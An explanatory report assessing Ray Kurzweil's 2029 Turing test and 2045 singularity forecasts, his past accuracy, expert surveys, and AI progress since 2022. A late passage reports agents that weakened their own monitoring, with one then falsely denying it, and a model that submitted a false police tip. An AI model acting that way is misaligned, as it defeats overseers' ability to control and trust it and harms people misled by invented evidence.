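# Ray Kurzweil's 2029 and 2045 forecasts on the Lex Fridman Podcast (2022)

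## What did Kurzweil predict on the podcast?

In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Ray Kurzweil* (2022), an episode dated 17 September 2022, Ray Kurzweil said that computers would pass the Turing test by 2029 and that the singularity would come by 2045. The host, Lex Fridman, is a computer scientist who interviews researchers and public figures. Kurzweil is an American inventor and author who has been forecasting the progress of computers since the 1980s. He invented the first print-to-speech reading machine for the blind and an early large-vocabulary speech recogniser. He was a director of engineering at Google by the time of Worth's *The Evolution Revolution*, a panel discussion of November 2016.

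In a Turing test, proposed by the British mathematician Alan Turing in 1950, a judge converses by text with a machine and with people and tries to tell which is which. Kurzweil uses the test as a measure of human-level AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI). This is AI that matches people across the full range of mental tasks, though definitions differ among forecasters. On the 2016 panel he described his 2029 milestone as "computers achieving the full range of human intelligence", while on the podcast he referred only to the Turing test. The singularity is his name for the point, which he dates to 2045, when merging with AI multiplies human intelligence beyond what we can now imagine. He took the word from physics, where no information gets out of a singularity, so nobody outside can tell what happens inside.

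The AI systems he and Fridman had in mind were large language models, neural networks that learn to predict and produce language from huge amounts of text. OpenAI's GPT-3 was two years old, and Google had LaMDA, which one of its engineers had said was conscious that summer. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, about ten weeks after the episode.

### The Turing test in 2029

Kurzweil attached conditions to 2029 that make the forecast a good deal harder to fulfil than the headline version. He predicted that a machine would pass "a valid Turing test", by which he meant one that lasts for hours and has a judge who is "fairly sophisticated" about what computers can and can't do. Even an average engineer, he thought, might miss things. He found Turing's own paper too thin to settle the matter, and recalled it as accepting 15 minutes of conversation. (Turing's figure was actually five minutes,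 in a prediction about computers around the year 2000.)

Kurzweil had objected to a short Turing test before. In June 2014 the University of Reading announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the test. In *My view on the chatbot claiming to pass the Turing test*, Kurzweil (2014) objected that the program posed as a 13-year-old with English as a second language, and that the conversations reportedly lasted only five minutes each, short enough to fool naive judges. When he asked the chatbot how many marbles would be in a bowl if he added two to the two already there, it replied "Not too many" and said it had forgotten the exact number. Kurzweil had a $20,000 bet with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor on whether a machine would pass the Turing test, but he did not claim this result as a win.

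The conditions he gave Fridman are vague, though. He began with "several hours", then said a machine might need "days or weeks" to really convince someone, and conceded that the whole thing is "not very well-defined". Anyone scoring the forecast will have to choose a version, because a machine that passed a three-hour test with an expert would meet his first condition but might not meet the one he gave a minute later.

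Kurzweil said that the machine that passes the Turing test will be a large language model, but that such models "have to go beyond what they're doing now". They lost track of chains of reasoning, he said, and were bad at arithmetic. As an example, he said that a model asked how many legs 10 elephants have would explain that each elephant has four, so the answer is 40, but that it didn't seem to understand the same question about 11 elephants. When Fridman wondered whether all humans would understand it, Kurzweil granted that they wouldn't, but said that we do expect a person to put a few facts together, if not perfectly.

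Kurzweil attributed much of the progress so far to larger models. He said that models with 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a network learns) hadn't worked very well, models with 100 billion worked fairly well, and developers were now aiming for a trillion. He said "bytes" for most of this passage, but his explanation makes clear he meant parameters.

Kurzweil also predicted that by 2029 "a large fraction of people" will believe that these systems are conscious. He expected the change to come gradually and thought it had already begun with the Google engineer, whose view of LaMDA he did not share. He himself would believe that a machine was conscious if it validly passed the test, but he called this a philosophical belief that nobody can prove. In KurzweilAI's *Gelernter, Kurzweil debate machine consciousness* (2006), the transcript of a debate at MIT, he had already argued that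 nobody could build a consciousness detector without putting philosophical assumptions into it. An opinion poll could still check his forecast, because it is only about what people will believe.

### From longer lives to the singularity

Kurzweil also hoped to see longevity escape velocity by the end of the 2020s. This is the point at which medicine adds at least one year to remaining life expectancy for every year that passes. He worded this forecast more loosely, saying "I think we can probably get there" and calling it his goal. It would start with people who are "very diligent" about their health and later become routine. He expected to live to the end of the decade himself, but could only tell relatives who were nearly 100 that people were working on it as fast as possible.

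He based this on what he calls simulated biology, in which computers try out treatments before any patient does. He said Moderna had created its Covid vaccine in two days by simulating billions of mRNA sequences, then spent ten months testing it. He expected simulation to cut testing to days as well, though he admitted that a whole body is more complicated to simulate. Testing is the weak point of the example, since by his own account it took nearly all the time and the simulation he described had not shortened it.

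Kurzweil predicted that in the 2030s people will connect the neocortex, the outer part of the brain "where we do our thinking", to computers in the cloud. Prototype brain–computer interfaces, devices that pass signals directly between a brain and a computer, existed in 2022, including the implant from Elon Musk's company Neuralink. Kurzweil judged that they carried far too little information per second. He expected nanobots, robots small enough to get inside the neocortex, to open a communication channel there instead. They wouldn't need much intelligence of their own. He said he probably wouldn't be the first to put one in his head, because the early ones would have limitations.

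Once brains have that connection, the artificial part of a person's thinking can keep growing with computing power. By 2045, he said, "we'll be able to multiply our intelligence many millions fold". He based this on charts of exponential growth in computing and on gains in software. It is less clear what would be multiplied, but the nearest thing to a unit in the conversation is the neocortex's 300 million "modules", which he proposed to multiply by ten, a hundred, a thousand or a million. He didn't address whether having a million times as many modules would make someone a million times as intelligent.

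### Merging with AI, and the dangers

Fridman asked Kurzweil for the probability that people would merge with AI rather than be replaced by it. Kurzweil gave no number, but he expected a merger, mostly because people have historically built technology to extend their own abilities and he saw AI as a continuation of that. Machines have taken over most of the work people did a century ago, yet according to charts from his forthcoming book, a larger share of the population now has a job and real income per person has risen greatly. He argued that a smartphone already makes its owner smarter. A brain connection would do the same from inside the body, and he expected it to become cheap, as phones did.

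The problem with this argument is that past machines took over only particular tasks, while a machine that matches people at every mental task would leave them much less to do. Kurzweil partly acknowledged this. Asked whether this time will be different, he said "That is the question", and the answer depends on how quickly people can merge with AI. If something like LaMDA or GPT-3 overcame its main problems while human intelligence stayed as it was, "that might be a negative scenario". But his own timetable follows roughly that order, with machines that pass for human in 2029 and brain connections at some point in the 2030s. He did not say how people would manage in between.

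Kurzweil said it was hard to choose which danger worried him most. He was still concerned about nuclear war but thought it unlikely, because no nuclear weapon had been used in war for 77 years. He discussed engineered viruses in more detail. He argued that natural viruses can be easy to spread or very deadly but not both, or humans wouldn't be here. Somebody could design one that is both and that causes no symptoms until a month after everybody has caught it. He also described a nanobot that copies itself in the natural environment and turns everything into more nanobots, which would destroy all biological life. He included misinformation on social networks among the dangers of advanced AI and said his book had a chapter on others. He did not mention an AI that pursues its own goals.

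### Did AI experts agree with him?

Kurzweil supported his 2029 forecast by claiming that "AI experts now basically agree with me." Forecasts had been moving towards his date, but his claim was inaccurate.

Kurzweil said Stanford "got very alarmed" by the 2029 forecast in his 1999 book and held an international conference of AI experts that same year. By his account, the conference included the first worldwide poll of AI experts. Their average estimate was 100 years, and 20% thought what he predicted would never happen.

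The event on record is a public symposium that the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter organised at Stanford on 1 April 2000. In a later talk, reproduced by the website LifeArchitect.ai in *Ray Kurzweil*, Kurzweil himself dates the conference to 2000 and says several hundred AI experts attended. According to Foresight Institute's *Controversial "Spiritual Robots" Debate now Online*, Kurzweil's 1999 book did help to prompt the symposium, along with a book from the same year by the roboticist Hans Moravec.

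According to the announcement, which Eugene Leitl forwarded to a mailing list, the event would have three main speakers and five panellists on a single afternoon, with audience participation in the final third. It was not an expert conference, and one attendee's report, Ceptual Institute's *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?*, puts the crowd at 700 to 800. Hofstadter told the audience that he had stacked the panel. Gondwanaland (2000), another attendee's account, explains that he had invited nobody who believes intelligence requires a biological brain, so the people most likely to answer "never" weren't on the stage.

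No poll appears in any of these accounts, and no other record of one has been found. A show of hands might have gone unreported, but it would have reflected only the views of the people who attended that Saturday. A remark by Moravec in the partial transcript at organism.earth is also hard to reconcile with a consensus of a century or more. He expected robots to develop over "thirty, forty years even", and said that this was about the time scale the speakers had all been talking about.

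Kurzweil has often told this story, usually together with a second poll from a 2006 Dartmouth College conference on the 50th anniversary of AI as a field, and the numbers he gives vary between tellings.

| Kurzweil's account | Stanford poll | Dartmouth poll |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 (KurzweilAI) | Hundreds of years, if ever | 50 years |
| 2014 (Kurzweil) | Hundreds of years, if ever | 25 to 50 years |
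| 2016 (Worth) | Hundreds of years, if ever; 25% said never | 50 years |
| 2022 (Lex Fridman Podcast) | Average of 100 years; 20% said never | Not mentioned |

A surviving result from the Dartmouth poll doesn't match what Kurzweil remembered. AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey* records that 41% of respondents expected computers to need more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% said "never". At most 18% gave a shorter answer, so there was no consensus of 25 to 50 years on that question. Kurzweil may have had another of the poll's seven questions in mind, since he remembered one about the Turing test. The poll was also a poor sample of experts, since many of the voters were probably students.

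In the 2014 essay, Kurzweil wrote that his prediction already "appears to be median view". On the podcast, however, he said that experts had been predicting 2042 only a year earlier, and 2030 a few weeks before the recording. If both accounts are right, expert opinion must have moved away from his prediction after the essay.

Kurzweil took those last two figures from Metaculus, a public forecasting website that combines its users' predictions. The machine-made transcripts misspell the name as "Meticulous". He presented the numbers as polls of AI experts, but anyone can forecast on the site.

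He probably meant the site's question about "weak" AGI. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, published after the release of GPT-4 in 2023, reports that about a year earlier the median was October 2042 for this question and mid-2057 for "strong" AGI. 2042 matches the year he gave, though the timing fits his "a year ago" only loosely. By 31 October 2022 the medians were 2028 for weak and 2040 for strong AGI, according to Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, has the strong question at 2039 on 11 October, from 314 forecasters. A figure of 2030 in late summer therefore fits the weak question and is a decade too early for the strong one. The site also has a question purely about a long Turing test, Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial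 Turing test?* (2022). It could conceivably have supplied the 2030, but not the figure from the year before, because it opened on 19 July 2022.

Metaculus's definition of weak AGI requires a single system to pass a Turing test, handle a test of common-sense reading, do well on the mathematics section of the SAT (the American college entrance exam) from images of the pages, and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The Turing test is of the kind that would have won the Loebner Silver Prize, a chatbot award. Kurzweil's version, with hours of questioning by a sophisticated judge, looks much more like the one in Metaculus's strong AGI question, which lasts two hours and has a judge who actively tries to expose the machine. The crowd's forecast for strong AGI was about 2039, ten years later than Kurzweil's 2029 date. But strong AGI also requires robotic skills and wide expertise, so the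 same forecasters may have expected a machine to pass the two-hour test sooner.

People with a better claim to be experts gave later dates. Hadshar reports on a Forecasting Research Institute tournament that closed six weeks after the podcast. Participants forecast when a single system would pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answer questions across many fields, solve interview-level programming problems and learn *Montezuma's Revenge*. The experts' median was 2046, with a 90% interval from 2029, Kurzweil's year, to 2097. The nine AI specialists among them had the same median. Superforecasters, who have a record of accurate short-range predictions, said 2060.

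The biggest sample comes from a survey that the research group AI Impacts sent in the summer of 2022 to 4,271 researchers who had published at one of two leading AI conferences the year before. Of these, 738 (17%) replied. According to Epoch AI's summary, the median date for human-level AI was 2059, with a 12% chance by 2030. The survey required machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, a higher standard than any Turing test, and researchers with unusual views may have been more inclined to reply. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI timelines* notes that the median was only about eight years earlier than in the 2016 survey, which left it three decades after Kurzweil's date.

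## Had he changed his forecasts, and how accurate was his record?

When Kurzweil spoke to Fridman, he had kept his 2029 forecast unchanged for 23 years and his 2045 forecast for 17. He had been much less consistent about the intermediate steps. People who have scored his older predictions have rated them from 7% to 86% accurate.

### Where the two dates came from

Kurzweil started with a 50-year range. In *Passing the Turing Test*, part of his 1990 book *The Age of Intelligent Machines*, he expected newspapers to begin reporting disputed passes from tests with naive judges or too little time for questions in the first decade of the 21st century. A pass that "no reasonable person familiar with the field" would question was much harder, and he placed it "sometime between 2020 and 2070". *Chronology*, the timeline at the back of the book, has the same range.

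He later described this forecast as the first half of the 21st century, which makes it look better than it was, because the range extends to 2070. The range's midpoint is 2045, the year he now gives for the singularity.

His strict conditions for the test also go back to 1990. He made up a news story about a disputed pass, in which the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky complains that the judge didn't know the state of the art in AI and hadn't had enough time. Kurzweil made much the same complaints about Eugene Goostman in 2014, so his podcast conditions predate capable chatbots.

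In his 1999 book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, Kurzweil replaced the range with a single year. The publisher of *The Singularity is Nearer*, which he was still writing when he met Fridman, traces the forecast of human-level intelligence by 2029 to the 1999 book and its 2005 sequel. Kurzweil (1999) gave whole chapters to 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. By 2009 he expected computers in clothing and jewellery, translating telephones in common use, and "virtual personalities" handling most routine business transactions. By 2019 a $1,000 computer would roughly match the computing power of a human brain, and people would mostly use computers by speech and gesture, through virtual-reality displays in their glasses and contact lenses. By 2029 machines would claim to be conscious and most people would believe them. His podcast forecast about belief in conscious machines therefore also dates from 1999.

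Kurzweil added the 2045 forecast in his 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* quotes him as expecting computers to pass the Turing test "by the end of the 2020s". He repeated both dates in a 2019 talk. According to COSM's *Tech Pioneer Ray Kurzweil We Will Merge with Computers by 2045*, he said then that 30% of AI experts agreed with him about 2029.

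He changed other forecasts a lot. In a February 2005 talk quoted in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (2010), he said that "by 2010 computers will disappear" into clothing and surroundings, and that images written onto the retina would provide full-immersion virtual reality. His 1999 book had forecast this for nine years later. He has also moved his forecast for longevity escape velocity, in this case to a later date. In his 2001 essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, he expected it within ten years, reasoning that life expectancy was already rising by almost half a year every year. The actual rise was about 0.2 years in the United States and 0.3 worldwide.

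In the table below, the year in brackets is when he made the forecast.

| Forecast | Earlier date | Later date |
|---|---|---|
| Undisputed pass of the Turing test | 2020 to 2070 (1990) | 2029 (1999 to 2022) |
| Singularity | 2045 (2005) | 2045 (2022) |
| Translating telephones | Early 2000s (1990) | Common by 2009 (1999) |
| Immersive virtual reality | 2019 (1999) | 2010 (2005) |
| High-capacity links between brains and computers | 2029 (1999) | 2030s (2022) |
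| Longevity escape velocity | About 2011 (2001) | End of the 2020s (2022) |

The delay to brain links matters most for the singularity, since Kurzweil expects people to reach it by merging with AI. He moved the links into the 2030s but kept 2045 as the date of the singularity, which leaves less time between the two.

### Scores from 86% to 7%

Kurzweil calculated the 86% figure himself in *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), where he reviewed 147 predictions for 2009 from his 1999 book. He marked 115 as entirely correct, 12 as "essentially correct", 17 as partially correct and 3 as wrong, and counted the first two groups as correct to reach 86%. He complained that critics had picked out his misses. One of them listed three accurate predictions and five false ones and left out nearly all the others. The complaint is fair, but the remedy is for someone other than Kurzweil to assess the whole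 list.

Stuart Armstrong assessed 172 statements about 2009 from Kurzweil's 1999 book in *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), published on LessWrong, a community blog about reasoning and AI. Nine volunteers rated the statements as true, weakly true, cannot decide, weakly false or false. Of their ratings, 42% were true or weakly true and 46% were false or weakly false. Among ratings from a separate group, recruited through the volunteering site Youtopia, 30% were true or weakly true and 57% were false or weakly false. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) also includes the book as one of its five cases.

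Armstrong told the volunteers to ask what a reader in 1999 would have understood by a prediction, and whether that reader could have profited from believing it. He told them not to give ambiguous statements the benefit of the doubt. He was more generous in other ways, telling them not to mark a prediction down for being obvious and to count anything that had come true by 2011.

In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with 105 statements about 2019. He kept the five-point scale but dropped the extra two years. In his call for volunteers, *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*, he asked whether each statement was true in 2019. Thirty-four people sent in ratings. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* gives the shares as 12% true, 12% weakly true, 10% cannot decide, 15% weakly false and 52% false. The volunteers were unanimous about only five statements,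 all of which they rated false. Most of the five were about virtual reality or simulated touch. The statement with the best average rating was that the human underclass would continue to be an issue.

The lowest score comes from a blogger's 2022 review of well-known futurists. The blogger used Wikipedia's list of Kurzweil's predictions because the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis had cited it alongside the 86% figure. The list covers predictions from several books, with dates up to 2019. The blogger found 59 of them clear enough to score and judged 4 to be right, which is 7%. Adding three more that were arguably clear enough, and counting all three as right, would raise this to 11%.

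| Scoring | Predictions | Judges | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, 2010 | 147 for 2009 | Kurzweil | 86% | 2% (12% partially correct) |
| Armstrong, 2013 | 172 for 2009 | 9 volunteers | 42% | 46% |
| Youtopia, 2013 | 171 of the same | Volunteers | 30% | 57% |
| Armstrong, 2020 | 105 for 2019 | 34 volunteers | 24% | 67% |
| Blogger, 2022 | 59, up to 2019 | One person | 7% | 93% |

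Kurzweil said in 2009 that by 2024 technology would be able to rejuvenate him to a biological age of forty. The book chapter *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) notes that "this doesn't seem to have worked out."

### Why the scores are so far apart

Kurzweil predicted, for example, that by 2009 computers with high-resolution displays would come in sizes ranging from a ring, a pin or a credit card to a thin book. He marked this as essentially correct, citing book-sized computers, the iPod nano, which was not much larger than a credit card, and a computer worn on the wrist. He did not cite a ring-sized computer. The blogger marked a shortened version of the prediction as wrong because it required all the sizes and only the book-sized computers existed. Both knew roughly the same facts about 2009, and a volunteer using Armstrong's scale could reasonably have chosen either "weakly true" or "weakly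 false".

Kurzweil's verdict on another prediction is harder to defend. He marked as entirely correct his forecast that personal computers would commonly be "embedded in clothing and jewelry". Some of his examples fit, such as running shoes with a microprocessor in the sole. But he also counted devices carried in shirt pockets and a line of jackets with up to 24 hidden pockets for gadgets. Few readers in 1999 would have thought a phone in a pocket was embedded in the shirt, so these examples wouldn't count under Armstrong's rules.

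He also interpreted the word "commonly" loosely. A critic had said he was wrong to predict that three-dimensional chips would be in common use by 2009. Kurzweil replied that most image sensor chips were already three-dimensional, then cited a forecast that chips with one such design would make up 6% of the semiconductor market by 2015. His defense was stronger in other cases. He had predicted only that displays projecting images onto the eye would exist, and they did, but a critic judged the prediction by whether they were widespread.

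The volunteers were also imperfect judges, because they were mostly readers of LessWrong and a futurology forum, and some may not have known which products were on sale. A commenter on Armstrong's results suggested showing them Kurzweil's evidence for each prediction to see how many would change their minds, which would have been a good test of whether ignorance explained the gap.

The scores also depend on how a judge divides the text. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use by 2009, mainly for long-distance travel, and that local roads would still be mostly conventional. Armstrong counted this as two statements. One of his volunteers marked the first false and the second true, so Kurzweil got half credit even though the only interesting part was wrong. A judge who treated the passage as one prediction would have given him no credit. Splitting can also lower his score,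 when one wrong assumption makes several statements false.

The blogger also objected that Armstrong's percentages are shares of all the ratings rather than shares of the predictions. Only 3 of the 105 statements about 2019 had an average rating that rounds to "true", so on that measure Kurzweil scored about 3%, not 12%. The objection is correct, but an average that rounds to "true" requires near-agreement among 34 people, which is hard to reach when the statements are vague. The blogger also called the pooled shares meaningless because volunteers could skip statements. That seems too harsh, since 24 of the 34 rated every statement, and the nine people in the 2013 exercise worked through the list in random order with only three slips.

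### Right, but a few years late?

Kurzweil's main defence is that his critics treat short delays as failures. He says he made his predictions by decade, so one that comes true a year or two after 2009 is still essentially correct. His best example is his prediction that the top supercomputer would perform 20 quadrillion operations per second by 2009. The fastest machine in late 2010 was almost eight times slower than that, and one critic called the prediction "wildly, laughably wrong". But IBM was already building Sequoia, a machine of the predicted speed that was due to start work in 2012. When performance grows exponentially, a shortfall this large may last only about three years.

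However, the gap between Kurzweil's score and everyone else's comes mainly from predictions he thinks came true on time, not from short delays. Armstrong's volunteers gave him until 2011, and still only 42% of their ratings were on the true side. The predictions Kurzweil counts as essentially correct add only 8 percentage points to his 86%, so he would still claim 78% without them.

Some of his predictions probably came true, but later than he claims. He defended his forecast of translating telephones by citing apps that appeared in 2009, one of which topped the iPhone chart in Japan. A reader commenting on Armstrong's results in 2020 thought people had only recently begun using translation apps in ordinary conversation. If so, Kurzweil was right about the technology but roughly a decade early.

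Kurzweil's 20-year forecasts did much worse than his 10-year ones, with 24% of ratings on the true side instead of 42%. If he were always early by the same few years, the two sets should have done about equally well, so his errors may grow with distance because progress is slower than he expects. The comparison is rough, because the 20-year forecasts were different statements and did not get the extra two years that the 10-year ones had. Armstrong suggested scoring the 20-year forecasts again in 2029, in case Kurzweil is ten years too optimistic, and in 2039, in case everything takes twice as long as he thinks. For the Turing test, a ten-year delay would mean 2039, and doubling the 30 years from 1999 would mean 2059.

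Kurzweil has prepared the same defence for 2029. In a film he made, an AI called Ramona fails the Turing test that year, which loses him the Kapor wager, and then passes in 2033. Kurzweil concedes that Kapor would have won the bet but says his own vision would still be essentially correct, since his critics think he is wrong by centuries. He has a point, because four years would be a small error in a forecast made thirty years ahead. But he never says how late a machine could pass before he would count himself wrong, so the defence could excuse any delay.

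### How much the record matters for human-level AI

Many of the misses were about what people would buy and use rather than what engineers could build. Kurzweil expected most teaching and meetings to be remote by 2019. That happened a year later, because of a pandemic rather than a sudden improvement in the technology. Only one machine has to pass a Turing test, whether or not anybody wants to buy it, so his mistakes about consumers shouldn't count for much against his 2029 forecast.

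Kurzweil also seems to do better on software than on hardware and biology, as the same reader noticed in 2020. He expected carbon nanotubes to replace silicon in chips by 2019, and they haven't. But speech recognition and live captioning arrived more or less as he described, as did the wide use of neural networks, which few people in 1999 would have predicted from the methods of the time. This is one reader's impression, not a count. If it's right, it supports the 2029 forecast more than the forecasts of nanobots and longer lives, which depend on biology and tiny machines.

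None of the percentages can serve as even a rough probability for the 2029 forecast. Many of the 147 predictions rest on the same trend in computing power, so they amount to far fewer than 147 separate tests. There is also no baseline, since nobody scored other forecasters from 1999 on the same questions. Armstrong thought even 30% was much better than chance, which made Kurzweil "an acceptable prognosticator, with very poor self-assessment", but he admitted that he had no decent way to work out what score chance would produce.

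His earlier forecasts about AI are the closest comparison, but there are only a few. In the 1990 chronology he predicted that a computer would be world chess champion by 2000, and IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. He predicted translating telephones about a decade too early. His forecast for self-driving cars is hard to score because he gave two time frames. In the chronology he put them in the early 2000s, which was many years too early, but elsewhere in the book he allowed until well into the first half of the century, which was about right.

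## Is AI on course for the 2029 forecast?

AI is probably on course to pass the Turing test that Kurzweil described to Fridman. By 2025 a language model could pass for human in a five-minute conversation, and by late 2026 such models were solving famous open problems in mathematics. But nobody seems to have run a test as long and as hard as the one he had in mind, and he has since forecast a more demanding milestone for 2029 as well.

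### The Kapor wager

Kurzweil's bet with Mitchell Kapor is the only version of the forecast with written rules, which the two men negotiated for months. They registered it with the Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking. Under Kapor and Kurzweil (2002), *Bet 1*, the $20,000 goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil wins.

*A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) gives the full rules. In each trial, each of three judges interviews one computer and three people by text message for two hours per candidate, or 24 hours in all. A session has at least three trials. The judges must not know the people, and every candidate may invent a life story. Each judge then decides whether each candidate is human or machine and ranks the four from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human). To pass, the computer must fool at least two of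 the three judges, and its median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the people.

Suppose the judges rank the computer 3, 2 and 3, person A 4, 4 and 2, person B 2, 3 and 4, and person C 1, 1 and 1. The medians are 3, 4, 3 and 1. A did better than the computer, but the computer ties with B and beats C. It therefore passes the ranking part, which only requires it to seem about as human as a typical person.

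The rules don't specify how many of a session's trials the computer must pass. A machine with a 50% chance in each of three independent trials would pass at least one of them 87.5% of the time, but all three only 12.5% of the time. A committee of three, with one member from each side and a neutral third, will write the detailed procedures, so its decision on this point could settle the bet. The committee also chooses the judges, who don't have to be experts, although Kapor's side will presumably want them to be.

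No official session is on record. Kurzweil could call one before 2029, but he would have to find the money for it, and the foundation doesn't have to hold more than two before the final one that year. The lack of a result is therefore weak evidence about what AI can do.

Kapor (2002), in *Why I Think I Will Win*, argued that people have bodies and emotions, and that most of what they know about physical and emotional experience is tacit, so nobody has written it down. A machine that learned by reading scanned books would lack this knowledge, and a smart judge could expose the machine by asking about the experience of being human. He accepted that a computer might get a perfect SAT score or win the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but he thought the difficulty was what it "does not know and cannot know". Kurzweil answered, in his *Response to Mitchell Kapor's "Why I Think I Will Win"*, that machines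 would have bodies too, real or virtual.

Neither Kapor nor Kurzweil quite foresaw how machines would learn to imitate people. Language models learned mostly by reading, which Kapor thought could produce only an idiot savant. He seems to have underestimated how much people have written about pain, food and embarrassment. Kurzweil's 2002 argument relied on reverse-engineering the brain, perhaps with scanners the size of blood cells travelling through its capillaries, but language models didn't need that. Kapor could still be right that a determined judge with two hours to spend would be able to tell a machine from a person.

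### Turing tests since 2022

The published tests are much shorter than the wager's test. In the largest, described in *Human or Not?* (Jannai et al., 2023), more than 1.5 million people chatted for two minutes with another person or a bot and then guessed which it was. They guessed correctly in 68% of all games and 60% of those with a bot.

The best-known result comes from *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025). Each judge spent five minutes in two simultaneous text conversations, one with a person and one with a machine, and then had to pick the human. Judges who could not tell the difference would pick the machine half the time. They picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, so they found it more convincing than the real people. Meta's Llama 3.1 got 56%, which was not reliably different from chance.

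Both models had instructions to play a shy young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Without that persona, GPT-4.5 fell to 36%. Its normal manner showed that it was an AI, and a page of instructions was enough to hide it, at least in a five-minute conversation.

Kurzweil could hardly accept this result after rejecting Eugene Goostman's in 2014. The conversations were just as short, while an interview in the wager lasts 24 times as long. The judges were students and paid online volunteers, and their skill is doubtful because 23% of them picked ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, over a person. The persona of a shy adult also gives the program an excuse for not answering, though less of one than Goostman's persona did.

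The wager's pass mark, by contrast, isn't especially high. If each judge independently had a 73% chance of being fooled, at least two out of three would be fooled 82% of the time. But it's unclear whether a machine could sustain a rate close to 73% in two-hour conversations with judges who know its weaknesses. Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria give some reason for doubt in *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025), where they found that an off-the-shelf model that could pass a simple version of the test failed a more demanding one. That suggests the format matters a lot, but an off-the-shelf model from 2025 is a poor guide to what a specially prepared one could do at the end of 2026, let alone in 2029.

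A strong model can also fail the Turing test by being too good, as Kurzweil argued in TWiT's *Intelligent Machines 851 Transcript* (2025), a machine-made transcript of a technology podcast. A friend of his had spent four days comparing two books, and a language model did the same job in 40 seconds. Any judge would recognise something that fast as a computer, so "it has to dumb itself down". He said it also needs a consistent personality, which models did not quite have yet.

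Kurzweil can win the bet only if someone chooses to build an AI that passes itself off as human. Developers generally train their chatbots to admit that they are AI, and one commenter on *AGI When?*, a question on the play-money prediction market Manifold, argues that nobody will ever train an AI to lie as thoroughly as the bet requires. Under the rules, Kurzweil would then lose. That seems too pessimistic, given how far GPT-4.5 got with a written persona. Anyone with a moderate budget can also retrain an open-weight model, one whose parameters are free to download. Still, Kurzweil could lose even if many AIs were capable of passing the test.

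### Language models since the podcast

Kurzweil told Fridman that the machine that passes the Turing test would be a large language model, and both systems that passed in Jones and Bergen's study are large language models. He also said that such models would first have to get better at reasoning and arithmetic.

Developers trained models to work through a problem in steps before answering, connected them to other software and deployed them as agents, which carry out long tasks on their own. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 50 unpublished calculations in theoretical physics, each of which would typically take a world expert up to about a day. The model got 49 of the final answers right. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a million-dollar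 prize. About 10,000 agents found the solution in 88 hours, according to *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, 2026). A mathematician disputes who deserves credit for the method, but not that the problem is solved.

Asking about the legs of 11 elephants would no longer help a judge tell an AI from a person. Models have overcome the specific weakness Kurzweil named, but a model can be excellent at physics and still not sound human when it talks about its childhood.

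Agents can often finish software projects that would take a skilled person a day or more, but they can still misjudge what they are allowed to do. In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders (Fortune, 2026, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*). *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, 2026) describes two agents that treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the systems monitoring them, one of which then falsely denied doing so.

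These failures would matter little in a text interview, but they matter more if AI has to do everything an educated person can, because most educated people don't need to be told not to invent evidence in a murder case.

### How many people think AI is conscious?

Kurzweil's forecast that "a large fraction of people" will believe in conscious machines by 2029 may already have come true, depending on how the question is asked. Colombatto and Fleming (2024), in *Folk psychological attributions of consciousness to large language models*, asked 300 Americans how capable ChatGPT was of having experiences. About two-thirds gave it at least some capacity. That includes everyone who chose anything above the bottom of the scale, even people who thought it very unlikely that ChatGPT could have experiences.

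The Sentience Institute, a research group, asked more directly in its 2023 survey on AI, morality and sentience. One in five American adults said that some existing AI systems were sentient, meaning able to have feelings. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports probability estimates instead. The median American put the chance that AI with subjective experience would exist by 2024 at 5%, and by 2034 at 30%. The median AI researcher's estimates were 1% and 25%.

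Kurzweil gave no number for "a large fraction". One in five arguably qualifies, but it is far below the "most people" in his 1999 book. All three surveys predate the agents of 2026, so they may understate current belief.

### How Kurzweil has restated 2029

Kurzweil has kept the 2029 date in every public restatement since the podcast, including his 2024 book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, but he has been less consistent about what he expects to happen by then.

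In a June 2024 interview with *Wired*, quoted by Mind Matters (2024), Kurzweil said that ChatGPT's poetry wasn't as good as the best human poets' and that AI might not reach that level until 2032. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who is sceptical of language models, took this to mean that Kurzweil had postponed his AGI forecast. Kurzweil emailed to correct him, and Marcus (2024) published the reply in *Clarification from Ray Kurzweil*. Kurzweil still defined AGI as AI that can do "any cognitive task an educated human can", and still expected it by 2029. He considered matching the best poets a higher bar that might take longer.

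That month he also told the radio programme Science Friday that his 1999 forecast had covered both the Turing test and AGI. He saw no reason to change the date but said the forecast would probably come true sooner (*'The Singularity Is Nearer,' Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil*, 2024).

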